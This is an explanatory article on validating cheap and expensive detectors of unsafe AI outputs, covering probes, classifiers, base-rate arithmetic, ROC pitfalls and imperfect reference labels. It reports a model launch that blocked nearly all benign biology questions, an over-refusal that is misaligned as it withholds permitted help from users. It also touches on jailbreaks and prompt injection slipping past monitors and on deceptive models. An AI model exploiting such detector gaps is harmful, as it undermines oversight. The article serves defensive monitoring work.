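# Validating cheap and expensive detectors of unsafe AI outputs

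## Cheap and expensive detectors, and how their errors are counted

Companies that offer large language models to the public use detectors to screen what those models write, often while the user waits. A detector is any procedure that marks an AI output, or a whole exchange between a user and a model, as safe or unsafe. Detectors range from a list of forbidden words to a virologist reading transcripts, and their running costs differ by a factor of many thousands. All detectors let some unsafe outputs through and flag some safe ones, and validating a detector means measuring how often it does each. This requires comparing its labels with reference labels, which may come from an expert, another AI model, or a slower and more expensive detector.

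Both errors can cause harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, asking "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it thought misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

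### What counts as unsafe

Building a detector requires first defining what it should find. Dangerous instructions, harmful actions by AI agents and deception each need their own definition.

Helpful and dangerous instructions can overlap. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom. Anthropic therefore writes rules, which it calls a constitution, for what its classifier should catch and what it should leave alone, and trains the classifier on data built from those rules. The classifier also blocks a safety margin of requests that are close to the forbidden ones but very probably harmless. By August 2026 the company had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, and it reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. Some of that reduction may come from a more accurate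 classifier and some from a change in what the rules forbid, but the announcement does not separate the two. Anthropic gave no rate for missed harmful requests, only an assurance that the new classifier still generally fires. A month later, it chose a wider margin for the cybersecurity filters of Fable 5.1 and accepted that some benign uses would stay blocked.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The record of an unsafe run may contain no objectionable sentence. A command that deletes files can be routine in one task and disastrous in another, so a detector has to judge the trajectory, which is the full sequence of steps. *AgentDoG* (2026) sorts unsafe trajectories by where the risk came from, how it showed in the agent's behaviour, and what harm followed. Ordinary lists of risks mix these dimensions. For example, they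 list prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the agent reads) beside unauthorised access, although the first is a source of risk and the second is a way of misbehaving that may well result from it. *ATBench* (2026), a test set that uses the same three dimensions, has 8 sources of risk, 14 failure modes and 10 kinds of harm. A detector tuned to catch wrong parameters in tool calls may be no help with an agent that never checks what its tools return.

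Deception is even harder to label, because it depends on more than the text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. A false sentence is not enough to qualify, since the model may be mistaken, may have made up a fact without any aim (a hallucination), or may be playing a dishonest character at the user's request. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but the behaviour looks more like a reflex than an attempt to make her believe anything in particular. Labelling a transcript as deceptive therefore requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet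 have examples they can label with confidence.

### The ladder of detectors

The cheapest detectors are keyword rules, which search the text for fixed words or patterns. They take less than a millisecond and ignore context. Statistical classifiers cost slightly more and learn from labelled examples which words and letter sequences tend to appear in unsafe text. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) priced several of these classifiers at cloud rates. The cheapest of these classifiers, a support vector machine (a method that finds a dividing boundary between two classes), cost $0.17 per million requests on ordinary processors.

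Probes do not read text at all. As a language model processes each token, a word or piece of a word, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights of the same length, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer, so the probe's own arithmetic is the only extra expense.

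*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much computation a probe needs on a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe reads about 188,000 activations per token, and each needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or about 8 billion per token, some 21,000 times as many. The paper assumes the layer count and width, but if both were doubled, the classifier would still need about 5,000 times as many operations as the probe.

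Probes use so little compute that a developer can run many at once, one for each hazard; *GateWatch* (2026) describes a stress test with 1,000. However, running a probe requires access to the model's internals, and a probe that works on one model may not work on another. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) covers probes on a single 8-billion-parameter model and does not test whether they transfer to other models.

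Small fine-tuned classifiers are separate language models that developers train further on labelled examples of a hazard. They process the text from scratch. Because some replies look harmless without the prompt, Cunningham and colleagues replaced a pair of classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the reply, with a single classifier that reads both together. This used about 50% more compute. Testers who were trying to break the system found serious gaps about half as often per query, but they found only 13 gaps before the change and 2 after it.

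A developer can also give a large general model a written policy and ask it to judge content against that policy, without special training. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open models made for this purpose. When the policy changes, the developer edits the document instead of collecting new training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for nuanced hazards, hazards with few labelled examples, and cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed. The method is slow and takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its internal version examines. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitoring model about as capable as the model it monitors could double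 the cost of the whole service.

Human experts are the most expensive detectors, and they also make mistakes. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) uses a data-labelling service's rate of 8 cents per item, roughly 100 times the price of a language-model query at the time. A human decision takes seconds to minutes, plus any time the item waits in a queue.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

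A hypothetical service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe, so its base rate (the share of all outputs that are unsafe) is 0.1%. The operator has two detectors. The cheap one costs 1 unit per output and has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The expensive one costs 100 units per output and has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe outputs that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of safe outputs that it leaves unflagged, and the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. Given the total number of outputs, we can use these two rates and the base rate to calculate how many safe and unsafe outputs the detector flags. The cheap detector correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs (95%) and wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 safe ones (5%).

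| | Cheap detector | Expensive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (unsafe, flagged) | 950 | 900 |
| Misses (unsafe, not flagged) | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms (safe, flagged) | 49,950 | 999 |
| Correct passes (safe, not flagged) | 949,050 | 998,001 |
| Cost of checking everything, in units | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

So the cheap detector finds 50 more unsafe outputs than the expensive one, but raises 50 times as many false alarms. Which is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

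Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe: hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms. Sensitivity is calculated only from unsafe outputs and specificity only from safe ones, but precision is calculated from both, so it changes with the base rate. Many papers combine precision and sensitivity into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum and doesn't count correct passes.

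Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is close to useless here because a detector that never flags anything scores 99.9%, slightly more than the expensive detector's 99.89%.

Most detectors produce a score and flag an output when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A detector that guesses at random gives a straight diagonal, and a good one gives a curve that bends towards high sensitivity at a low false-positive rate. The area under the curve is a useful summary, equal to the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. However, most of that area lies over false-positive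 rates that no operator would tolerate. At a rate of 10%, the invented service would already have 99,900 false alarms. A prompted model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single point instead of a curve.

The sensitivity and specificity of each invented detector also give only one point on its curve, which doesn't show how it would perform at other thresholds. Suppose the operator raised the cheap detector's threshold until it also flagged only 0.1% of safe outputs. Its sensitivity might fall to 92%, which would make it the better detector at a hundredth of the price, or to 20%. A fair comparison has to hold one kind of error fixed. Cunningham and colleagues do this by setting every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and then comparing how many attacks each one misses.

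### Price and accuracy are separate properties

In that comparison, on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract weapons-related information, a linear probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and nearly matched the larger one. The probe probably benefits from reusing activations already computed by Claude Sonnet 4, a bigger model than either classifier. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Kramár and colleagues also report probes that perform nearly as well as prompted Gemini models at a small fraction of the cost.

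Among the more expensive detectors, paying more does not reliably get better verdicts either. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI models with a team of professional reviewers at sorting 1,500 social-media videos for advertisers. The reviewers cost $974 and reached an F1 of 0.98. GPT-4o cost $419 and scored 0.87, while its compact version cost $25 and scored 0.88. The best score among the models, 0.91, was available for $28. Two of the models marked a lawn-care company's video as drug content because of the title "grass dealer", an error typical of keyword lists. The researchers work for Zefr, an advertising-technology company, and the human score is based on a senior colleague's check of a sample, so the reviewers' lead may be somewhat overstated. OpenAI found that its small policy-reading models did slightly better than the much larger gpt-5-thinking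 at matching several policies at once (46.3% and 43.6% against 43.2%), and that dedicated classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat the policy-readers.

The ranking can also reverse depending on the data. Majhi and colleagues tested detectors of malicious prompts (inputs rather than outputs) on attacks from familiar sources, on the same material with its characters altered, and on attacks from sources left out of the training data. In the table below, LightGBM is a decision-tree method that uses word and letter counts, while DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2-2B are fine-tuned language models.

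| Detector | Price per million requests | F1, familiar sources | F1, altered characters | Sensitivity, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | $0.17 | 0.964 | 0.910 | 27% |
| LightGBM | $2.77 | 0.968 | 0.948 | 26% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | $7.68 | 0.963 | 0.684 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | $13.54 | 0.974 | 0.687 | 67% |

On familiar material, the expensive detectors cost 80 times as much as the cheap ones and score one hundredth of a point higher on F1. The cheap detectors do much better on altered text, but they miss nearly three-quarters of unfamiliar attacks, because a classifier built on word counts gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data. Probe performance also varies with the data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, the same probe design reaches an F1 of 99% on one set of harmful content and 83% and 84% on two others.

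The last column of the table gives sensitivity because F1 would be misleading there. Of the prompts from unfamiliar sources, 97% were malicious, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 0.985. Of the familiar prompts, 55% were malicious, and 55% of the videos in the advertising study were risky. The rate in the invented service is one in a thousand, so precision and F1 measured on test sets like these don't apply to it.

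## Why most alarms are false when unsafe outputs are rare

In the invented service, almost every output the cheap detector flags is safe. It has 950 hits and 49,950 false alarms, a precision of 1.9%, while the expensive detector has 900 hits and 999 false alarms, a precision of 47%. Both detectors have sensitivities and specificities of at least 90%, and Bayes' rule explains why they still raise so many false alarms.

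The rule is easiest to use with odds, which here compare the number of unsafe outputs with the number of safe ones. Before a detector runs, the odds that an output is unsafe are 1,000 to 999,000, or 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an alarm is for an unsafe output than for a safe one:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

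A detector flags a share of the unsafe outputs equal to its sensitivity and a share of the safe ones equal to its false-positive rate. The odds that a flagged output is unsafe are therefore the starting odds, here 1 to 999, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For the cheap detector the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so the odds after an alarm are 19 to 999 and the precision is 19 ÷ (19 + 999), or 1.9%. For the expensive detector the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.001 = 900, so the odds are 900 to 999 and the precision is 47%.

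An alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the detector's likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against an output being unsafe, which are 999 to 1 here. Perfect sensitivity would raise the cheap detector's ratio only from 19 to 20 and its precision from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas cutting its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise its precision to 16%. As a rule of thumb, half of the alarms can be true only if the false-positive rate is no higher than the base rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, apply this reasoning at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. They calculate that if 0.1% of the content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's positive labels wrong. They therefore tune the model's instructions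 mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

The cheap detector is still useful despite its low precision. An output that it flags is about 19 times as likely to be unsafe as a randomly chosen one, and the operator can set aside 95% of the traffic while missing 50 unsafe outputs. If an alarm only triggers a second check, a precision of 1.9% may be good enough. If it blocks a user's request, the detector blocks more than 50 harmless requests for each unsafe output it stops. Some false alarms are also close to being correct. When Pinterest's experts reviewed the model's false positives, they mostly found borderline material.

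### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to judge an alarm by how good the test is and forget how rare the hazard is, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, was the first to describe the problem fully for computer-security alarms. He starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

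Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. At 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 98% are. Missing some intrusions affects precision much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, reducing sensitivity from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 67% to 58%. Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, and suggested that the required false-alarm rate might be unattainable. Axelsson softened this to "perhaps in some cases" in a later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

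When a detector passes an output, the result is less reassuring than it looks. Only about 1 in 19,000 of the outputs that the hypothetical cheap detector passes is unsafe, but that is mostly because 999 in 1,000 outputs were safe before any check.

The same arithmetic applies to lie-detector tests for staff at US government laboratories, which a National Research Council committee reviewed in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The report considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies, the same base rate as in the invented service. The committee assumed a test more accurate than the evidence supported and compared two thresholds. The first two rows below are its figures, and the precision and accuracy follow from them.

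| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail the test | 1,598 | 39 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

The threshold with 99.5% accuracy lets 8 of the 10 spies through. The National Research Council points out that with the other threshold, managers would have to put many loyal people's careers on hold or pay for long investigations to find the few real threats. The committee concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening.

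Tests of AI systems can have the same problem. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe an automated tool that attacked a model and reported many successes. When they read the transcripts, they found that most of these were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical scorer that has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If 5% of attacks really succeed, the scorer's precision is 14%, so about six of every seven reported successes are false.

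### What a balanced test set conceals

Developers rarely test detectors on a random sample of traffic, because 1,000 outputs from a service like the invented one would contain about one unsafe case. They add unsafe examples until there are enough to study. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which evaluates detectors of prompt injection, uses one test set with 432 injected texts and 585 clean ones and another with 2,435 and 1,200. The added cases do not distort sensitivity or specificity, but they inflate precision:

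| Base rate | Precision of the cheap detector | Precision of the expensive detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 47% |

On a benchmark where half the outputs are unsafe, the two detectors score almost the same. The cheap one is slightly ahead on accuracy (95.0% against 94.95%) and F1 (0.950 against 0.947), so a buyer who chose by the benchmark would pick it. In the invented service, however, its F1 falls to 0.04, while the expensive detector's falls to 0.62.

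The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, but a high value can still mislead. With an area of 0.99, on average 1% of the safe outputs rank above an unsafe one, which is 9,990 outputs in the invented service.

A high area under the curve also doesn't guarantee that a detector works at the low false-positive rates an operator can use. Suppose every unsafe output scores higher than 93% of safe outputs and lower than the other 7%. The area is then 0.93, but at a false-positive rate of 5% the detector catches nothing. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case among detectors that read a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. For one family of jailbreaks, a detector called MTK had an area of 0.942 on the model Llama-2 but caught only 11% of the attacks at a false-positive rate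 of 5.4%. At 7.6% it caught all of them, because the remaining attacks had scored just below the first threshold.

Ranking detectors by area under the curve can put them in the wrong order for use at a low false-positive rate. Averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks on Llama-2, MTK had an area of 0.935, while a simple filter for improbable text had 0.574, not much better than guessing. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, the simple filter caught 17% of the attacks and MTK 12.5%. None of the internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% at that rate on any of four models, although the best area was 0.962. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal among detectors of prompt injection. PromptGuard had a larger area than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught 12.8% of attacks while InjecGuard caught 20.4%.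 PromptGuard was ahead again at 0.1%, so a comparison made at one false-positive rate may not hold at another.

For this reason, many researchers now fix a low false-positive rate and report the sensitivity there, but they disagree on what counts as low. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports results at 1%, 5% and 10%, and 1% is a common choice elsewhere. Even 1% is too high for the invented service, because it means 9,990 false alarms and at most 1,000 true ones. Jacob and colleagues' best detector, which had an area of 0.998, shows how much results change at false-positive rates below 1%. The last column applies their results to a base rate of 0.1%.

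| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 176 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 951 | 49% |

This detector has to miss more than half of the attacks for about half of its alarms to be true. These figures may overstate the detector's performance, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used for testing. They recommend that others use separate data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also chooses thresholds on its test data and notes that this favours the detectors.

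False alarms are more frequent per task than per text, because an agent may read dozens of web pages and files during one task. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per text and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless tasks with 20 texts will include at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore also reports the share of harmless tasks in which a detector flagged anything.

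### How many test cases a low rate needs

Showing that a detector has a very low false-positive rate takes many safe test cases. Suppose a developer runs a detector on n independent safe outputs and it flags none of them. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. A developer needs 3,000 safe cases with no false alarms to support a rate below 0.1%, and 30,000 to support one below 0.01%. One false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

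In practice, the developer needs either a bigger test or a detector whose true error rate is well below the claimed rate. A detector with a true rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases, while one with a true rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance. Measuring the rate takes even more data than showing that it is below a limit. A developer needs around 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 safe outputs, to measure a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value.

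By the same rule, a developer whose detector catches all of 60 unsafe cases can claim a sensitivity of at least 95%. Finding those 60 cases by random sampling would mean labelling about 60,000 of the hypothetical service's outputs, so developers write or collect unsafe cases separately.

Many published test sets are too small to measure the low false-alarm rates that matter here. *Passing the Test You Trained On* includes a set of 339 clean tool outputs, on which even zero false alarms would show only that the rate is below 0.9%. On its largest clean set, which has 7,504 ordinary texts, zero false alarms would show that the rate is below 0.04%.

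The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same traffic the detector will run on, and both assumptions can fail. For one jailbreak family that Tehabsim and colleagues studied, the prompts in the public data were all variations on a single harmful request, so the team built another set with 850 different requests. They also set thresholds on 200 curated instructions, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. With so few prompts, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and they calculate that chance alone could push the true rate to about 9%. On prompts from real users, MTK's rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The rate was lower when they set the threshold on equally small samples of real prompts, so most of the error came from the difference between curated and real prompts, which a larger curated sample would not have fixed.

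### What the flag rate can show

Labelling thousands of outputs is expensive, but a developer can get an upper bound on the false-positive rate without labelling any. The flag rate, the share of all outputs that a detector flags, combines true and false alarms:

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

If a detector flags at least as large a share of unsafe outputs as of safe ones, its false-positive rate cannot be higher than its flag rate. The invented cheap detector flags 5.09% of all outputs, only slightly above its false-positive rate of 5%. The expensive one flags 0.19%, nearly twice its false-positive rate of 0.1%, because almost half of its alarms are genuine.

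Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow deployment, on real traffic but without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It therefore wrongly flagged at most about 500 exchanges per million, whatever the mix of users. The figure for Anthropic's earlier system comes from a much smaller sample. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

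The flag rate alone doesn't show how many unsafe outputs a detector misses. A detector that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero and misses all of them. A detector that flags 0.05% of traffic might be catching 500 dangerous answers per million or flagging 500 harmless answers to chemistry students. If the operator also knew the base rate, the flag rate would put an upper limit on sensitivity. In the invented service, a detector that flagged only 500 outputs would miss at least half of the 1,000 unsafe ones. Without the base rate, a low flag rate is reassuring only if the detector also has high sensitivity, measured at the same threshold on known unsafe cases.

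### When the base rate is unknown or changes

All these precision figures depend on a base rate that nobody knows. Axelsson conceded that the probabilities in the intrusion example were subjective. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical behaviour by other models, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. That number is an estimate of how many user queries are malicious, and the paper describes this as only the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. At 8%, the invented cheap detector would have a precision of 62% instead of 1.9%. Estimating the base rate from a detector's own alarms is possible but introduces further errors.

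The base rate also differs between users and changes over time, because attackers concentrate their attempts. If half of the outputs to one account are unsafe, 95% of the cheap detector's alarms on that account are true, although its precision across the whole service is near 2%. Counting alarms per account can therefore help an operator. Repeated alarms are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because a biologist with harmless questions may set off the same false alarm every day.

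Suppose a wave of attacks raises the number of unsafe outputs from 1,000 to 10,000 per million. The cheap detector's precision rises to 16%, so an operator who tracks only precision could wrongly conclude that the detector has improved. Its flag rate rises only from 5.1% to 5.9%, because most of its flags are false alarms. The expensive detector's flag rate rises from 0.19% to 1.0%, which an operator would notice.

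Reporting only sensitivity and the false-positive rate avoids dependence on the base rate, but attackers can still lower sensitivity by shifting towards the cases that a detector misses. At the same threshold on Llama-3, MTK caught 96% of one family of jailbreaks and 0.2% of another, so its average sensitivity depends on how many of each the testers included. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that sensitivity also differed between requests the model refused and those it answered. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, a linear probe with an area under the curve of 0.91 caught 67% of the indirectly worded harmful requests that the model refused anyway, but only 21% of those it answered.

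A useful report on a detector therefore gives its sensitivity for each kind of unsafe case, and its false-positive rate with the number and source of the safe cases used to measure it. It also gives precision at several base rates, as the table for the two invented detectors does, so that operators can look up the precision at the base rate they expect in normal use and at the one they fear during an attack.

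## Scoring a cheap detector against an imperfect reference

The reference labels that developers use to score a detector usually contain errors. Suppose the operator of the invented service uses the expensive detector as the reference. That detector marks 1,899 outputs unsafe, but only 900 of them are. A cheap detector that flagged all 1,000 unsafe outputs and nothing else would match 900 of the 1,899 labels, so its sensitivity would appear to be 47%. The operator would also count its other 100 flags as false alarms, although they are unsafe outputs that the expensive detector missed.

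### When the two detectors err independently

The size of the distortion depends on whether the two detectors make their mistakes on the same outputs. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent. Among the unsafe outputs, knowing one detector's verdict then doesn't help to predict the other's, and the same holds among the safe ones. On that assumption, the two invented detectors divide the million outputs like this:

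| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| Only the cheap detector flags | 95 | 49,900 | 49,995 |
| Only the expensive detector flags | 45 | 949 | 994 |
| Neither flags | 5 | 948,101 | 948,106 |

The cheap detector flags 905 of the 1,899 outputs that the reference marks unsafe, so its apparent sensitivity is 47.7%, although its true sensitivity is 95%. The apparent figure is slightly higher than the flawless detector's 47.4% because the cheap detector happens to share 50 false alarms with the reference. Its apparent specificity, 94.99%, is almost exactly right because nearly everything the reference marks safe is safe.

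Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the general formulas for medical tests. Let b be the base rate, S and F the sensitivity and false-positive rate of the detector under test, and Sᵣ and Fᵣ those of the reference. With independent errors,

apparent sensitivity = [b × S × Sᵣ + (1 − b) × F × Fᵣ] ÷ [b × Sᵣ + (1 − b) × Fᵣ]

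apparent specificity = [b × (1 − S) × (1 − Sᵣ) + (1 − b) × (1 − F) × (1 − Fᵣ)] ÷ [b × (1 − Sᵣ) + (1 − b) × (1 − Fᵣ)]

The cheap detector's apparent sensitivity is P × S + (1 − P) × F, where P is the reference's precision, S is the cheap detector's true sensitivity, and F is its false-positive rate. In the invented service P is only 47%, so more than half of the outputs labeled "unsafe" in the test are safe. A good detector correctly leaves these unflagged, which lowers its apparent sensitivity. The reference's misses distort the result much less. If the expensive detector still missed 10% of unsafe outputs but never raised a false alarm, the cheap detector's apparent sensitivity would equal its true sensitivity of 95%.

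The distortion can be large even when the hazard is fairly common. In a worked example in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, 100 of 1,000 cases are positive and the reference labels 90% of each class correctly. Against this reference, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 50%.

An operator who knows the reference's error rates can solve the formulas backwards for the detector's true sensitivity and specificity. Sherwin's example is a test with an apparent sensitivity of 76% and an apparent specificity of 80%. If the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's corrected values are 91% and 86%. If the reference has 75% and 90% instead, the corrected values are 85% and 100%. Sherwin's formula returns an impossible 101.5% for that last specificity, which suggests that those reference error rates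 don't fit the data.

When unsafe outputs are rare, the correction needs a very precise value for the reference's specificity. Suppose the operator believed the expensive detector's specificity was 99.95% when it was really 99.9%. From the same million outputs, the cheap detector's corrected sensitivity would be 63% instead of the true 95%. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a false-positive rate as high as 0.05% takes about 6,000 expert-labelled safe outputs with no false alarms.

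The reference's error rates can also change with the model whose outputs it labels. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to exam questions and scored each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3. The gap was smaller on mathematics (0.52 against 0.40). These judges marked answers right or wrong, but a safety judge could have the same problem. A developer who has measured a reference's errors on one model should measure them again on a new one.

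### When the cheap detector copies the reference's mistakes

Sherwin considers independent errors a reasonable assumption if the two tests work by different mechanisms. It is a poor assumption for a cheap detector trained on the expensive detector's labels, because training rewards the detector for reproducing those labels, including the wrong ones.

At the extreme, the cheap detector would flag the same 1,899 outputs as the expensive one. Scored against the expensive detector, it would have a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, but it would miss 100 unsafe outputs, and more than half of its alarms would be false.

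Partial copying also inflates the score. Suppose the cheap detector still caught 950 unsafe outputs and raised 49,950 false alarms, but those false alarms included half of the reference's 999 false alarms instead of 50. Its real error rates would be the same, but its apparent sensitivity would rise from 48% to 71%. An operator comparing this detector with an equally good one trained on experts' labels would choose the one that partly copies the reference.

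Two detectors may also tend to miss the same unsafe outputs even if neither learned from the other. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which a new test has a sensitivity of 80% and the reference detects only half of the sick patients but raises no false alarms. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity is correct, at 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick, its apparent sensitivity is 96%. The correlation raises the share of sick patients detected by both tests from 40% to 48%, while the reference still detects 50%, so the new test seems to detect 48 out of every 50.

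An imperfect reference can make a detector look worse or better than it is, and the score alone doesn't show which. The safest remedy is to train the cheap detector on plentiful labels from the expensive one, then score it on a smaller set of outputs that experts have labelled without seeing either detector's results.

### When reviewers check only flagged outputs

Experts are expensive, so an operator may ask them to review only the outputs that the cheap detector flagged. The experts can then measure the detector's precision, but they can't count the unsafe outputs it missed. Suppose the hypothetical cheap detector flags 50,900 outputs. Perfect reviewers would find that 950 of these are unsafe, but they would not know whether the 949,100 unflagged outputs include another 50 unsafe ones or another 5,000.

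Suppose the reviewers also check 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs, make no mistakes, and find nothing unsafe. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of the unflagged outputs, or about 285, could still be unsafe. The detector's sensitivity could then be as low as 950 ÷ (950 + 285), or 77%. Finding nothing is the most likely result, with a chance of about 59%, because the sample contains an average of only about 0.5 missed outputs. To support a claim of 90% sensitivity, the reviewers would have to check about 27,000 unflagged outputs without finding a miss.

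If the expensive detector were used for these checks, it would mark about ten of the 10,000 unflagged outputs as unsafe, nearly all of them wrongly. The cheap detector's estimated sensitivity would again be about 48%.

Medical researchers call the distortion from selective checking verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only the people who had biopsies gives the scan a sensitivity of 50 ÷ 55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35 ÷ 60, or 58%.

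The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, extends the results of the checked cases to the unchecked ones with the same test result. In the terms used for AI outputs,

caught = number flagged × share of the checked flagged outputs that are unsafe

missed = number unflagged × share of the checked unflagged outputs that are unsafe

corrected sensitivity = caught ÷ (caught + missed)

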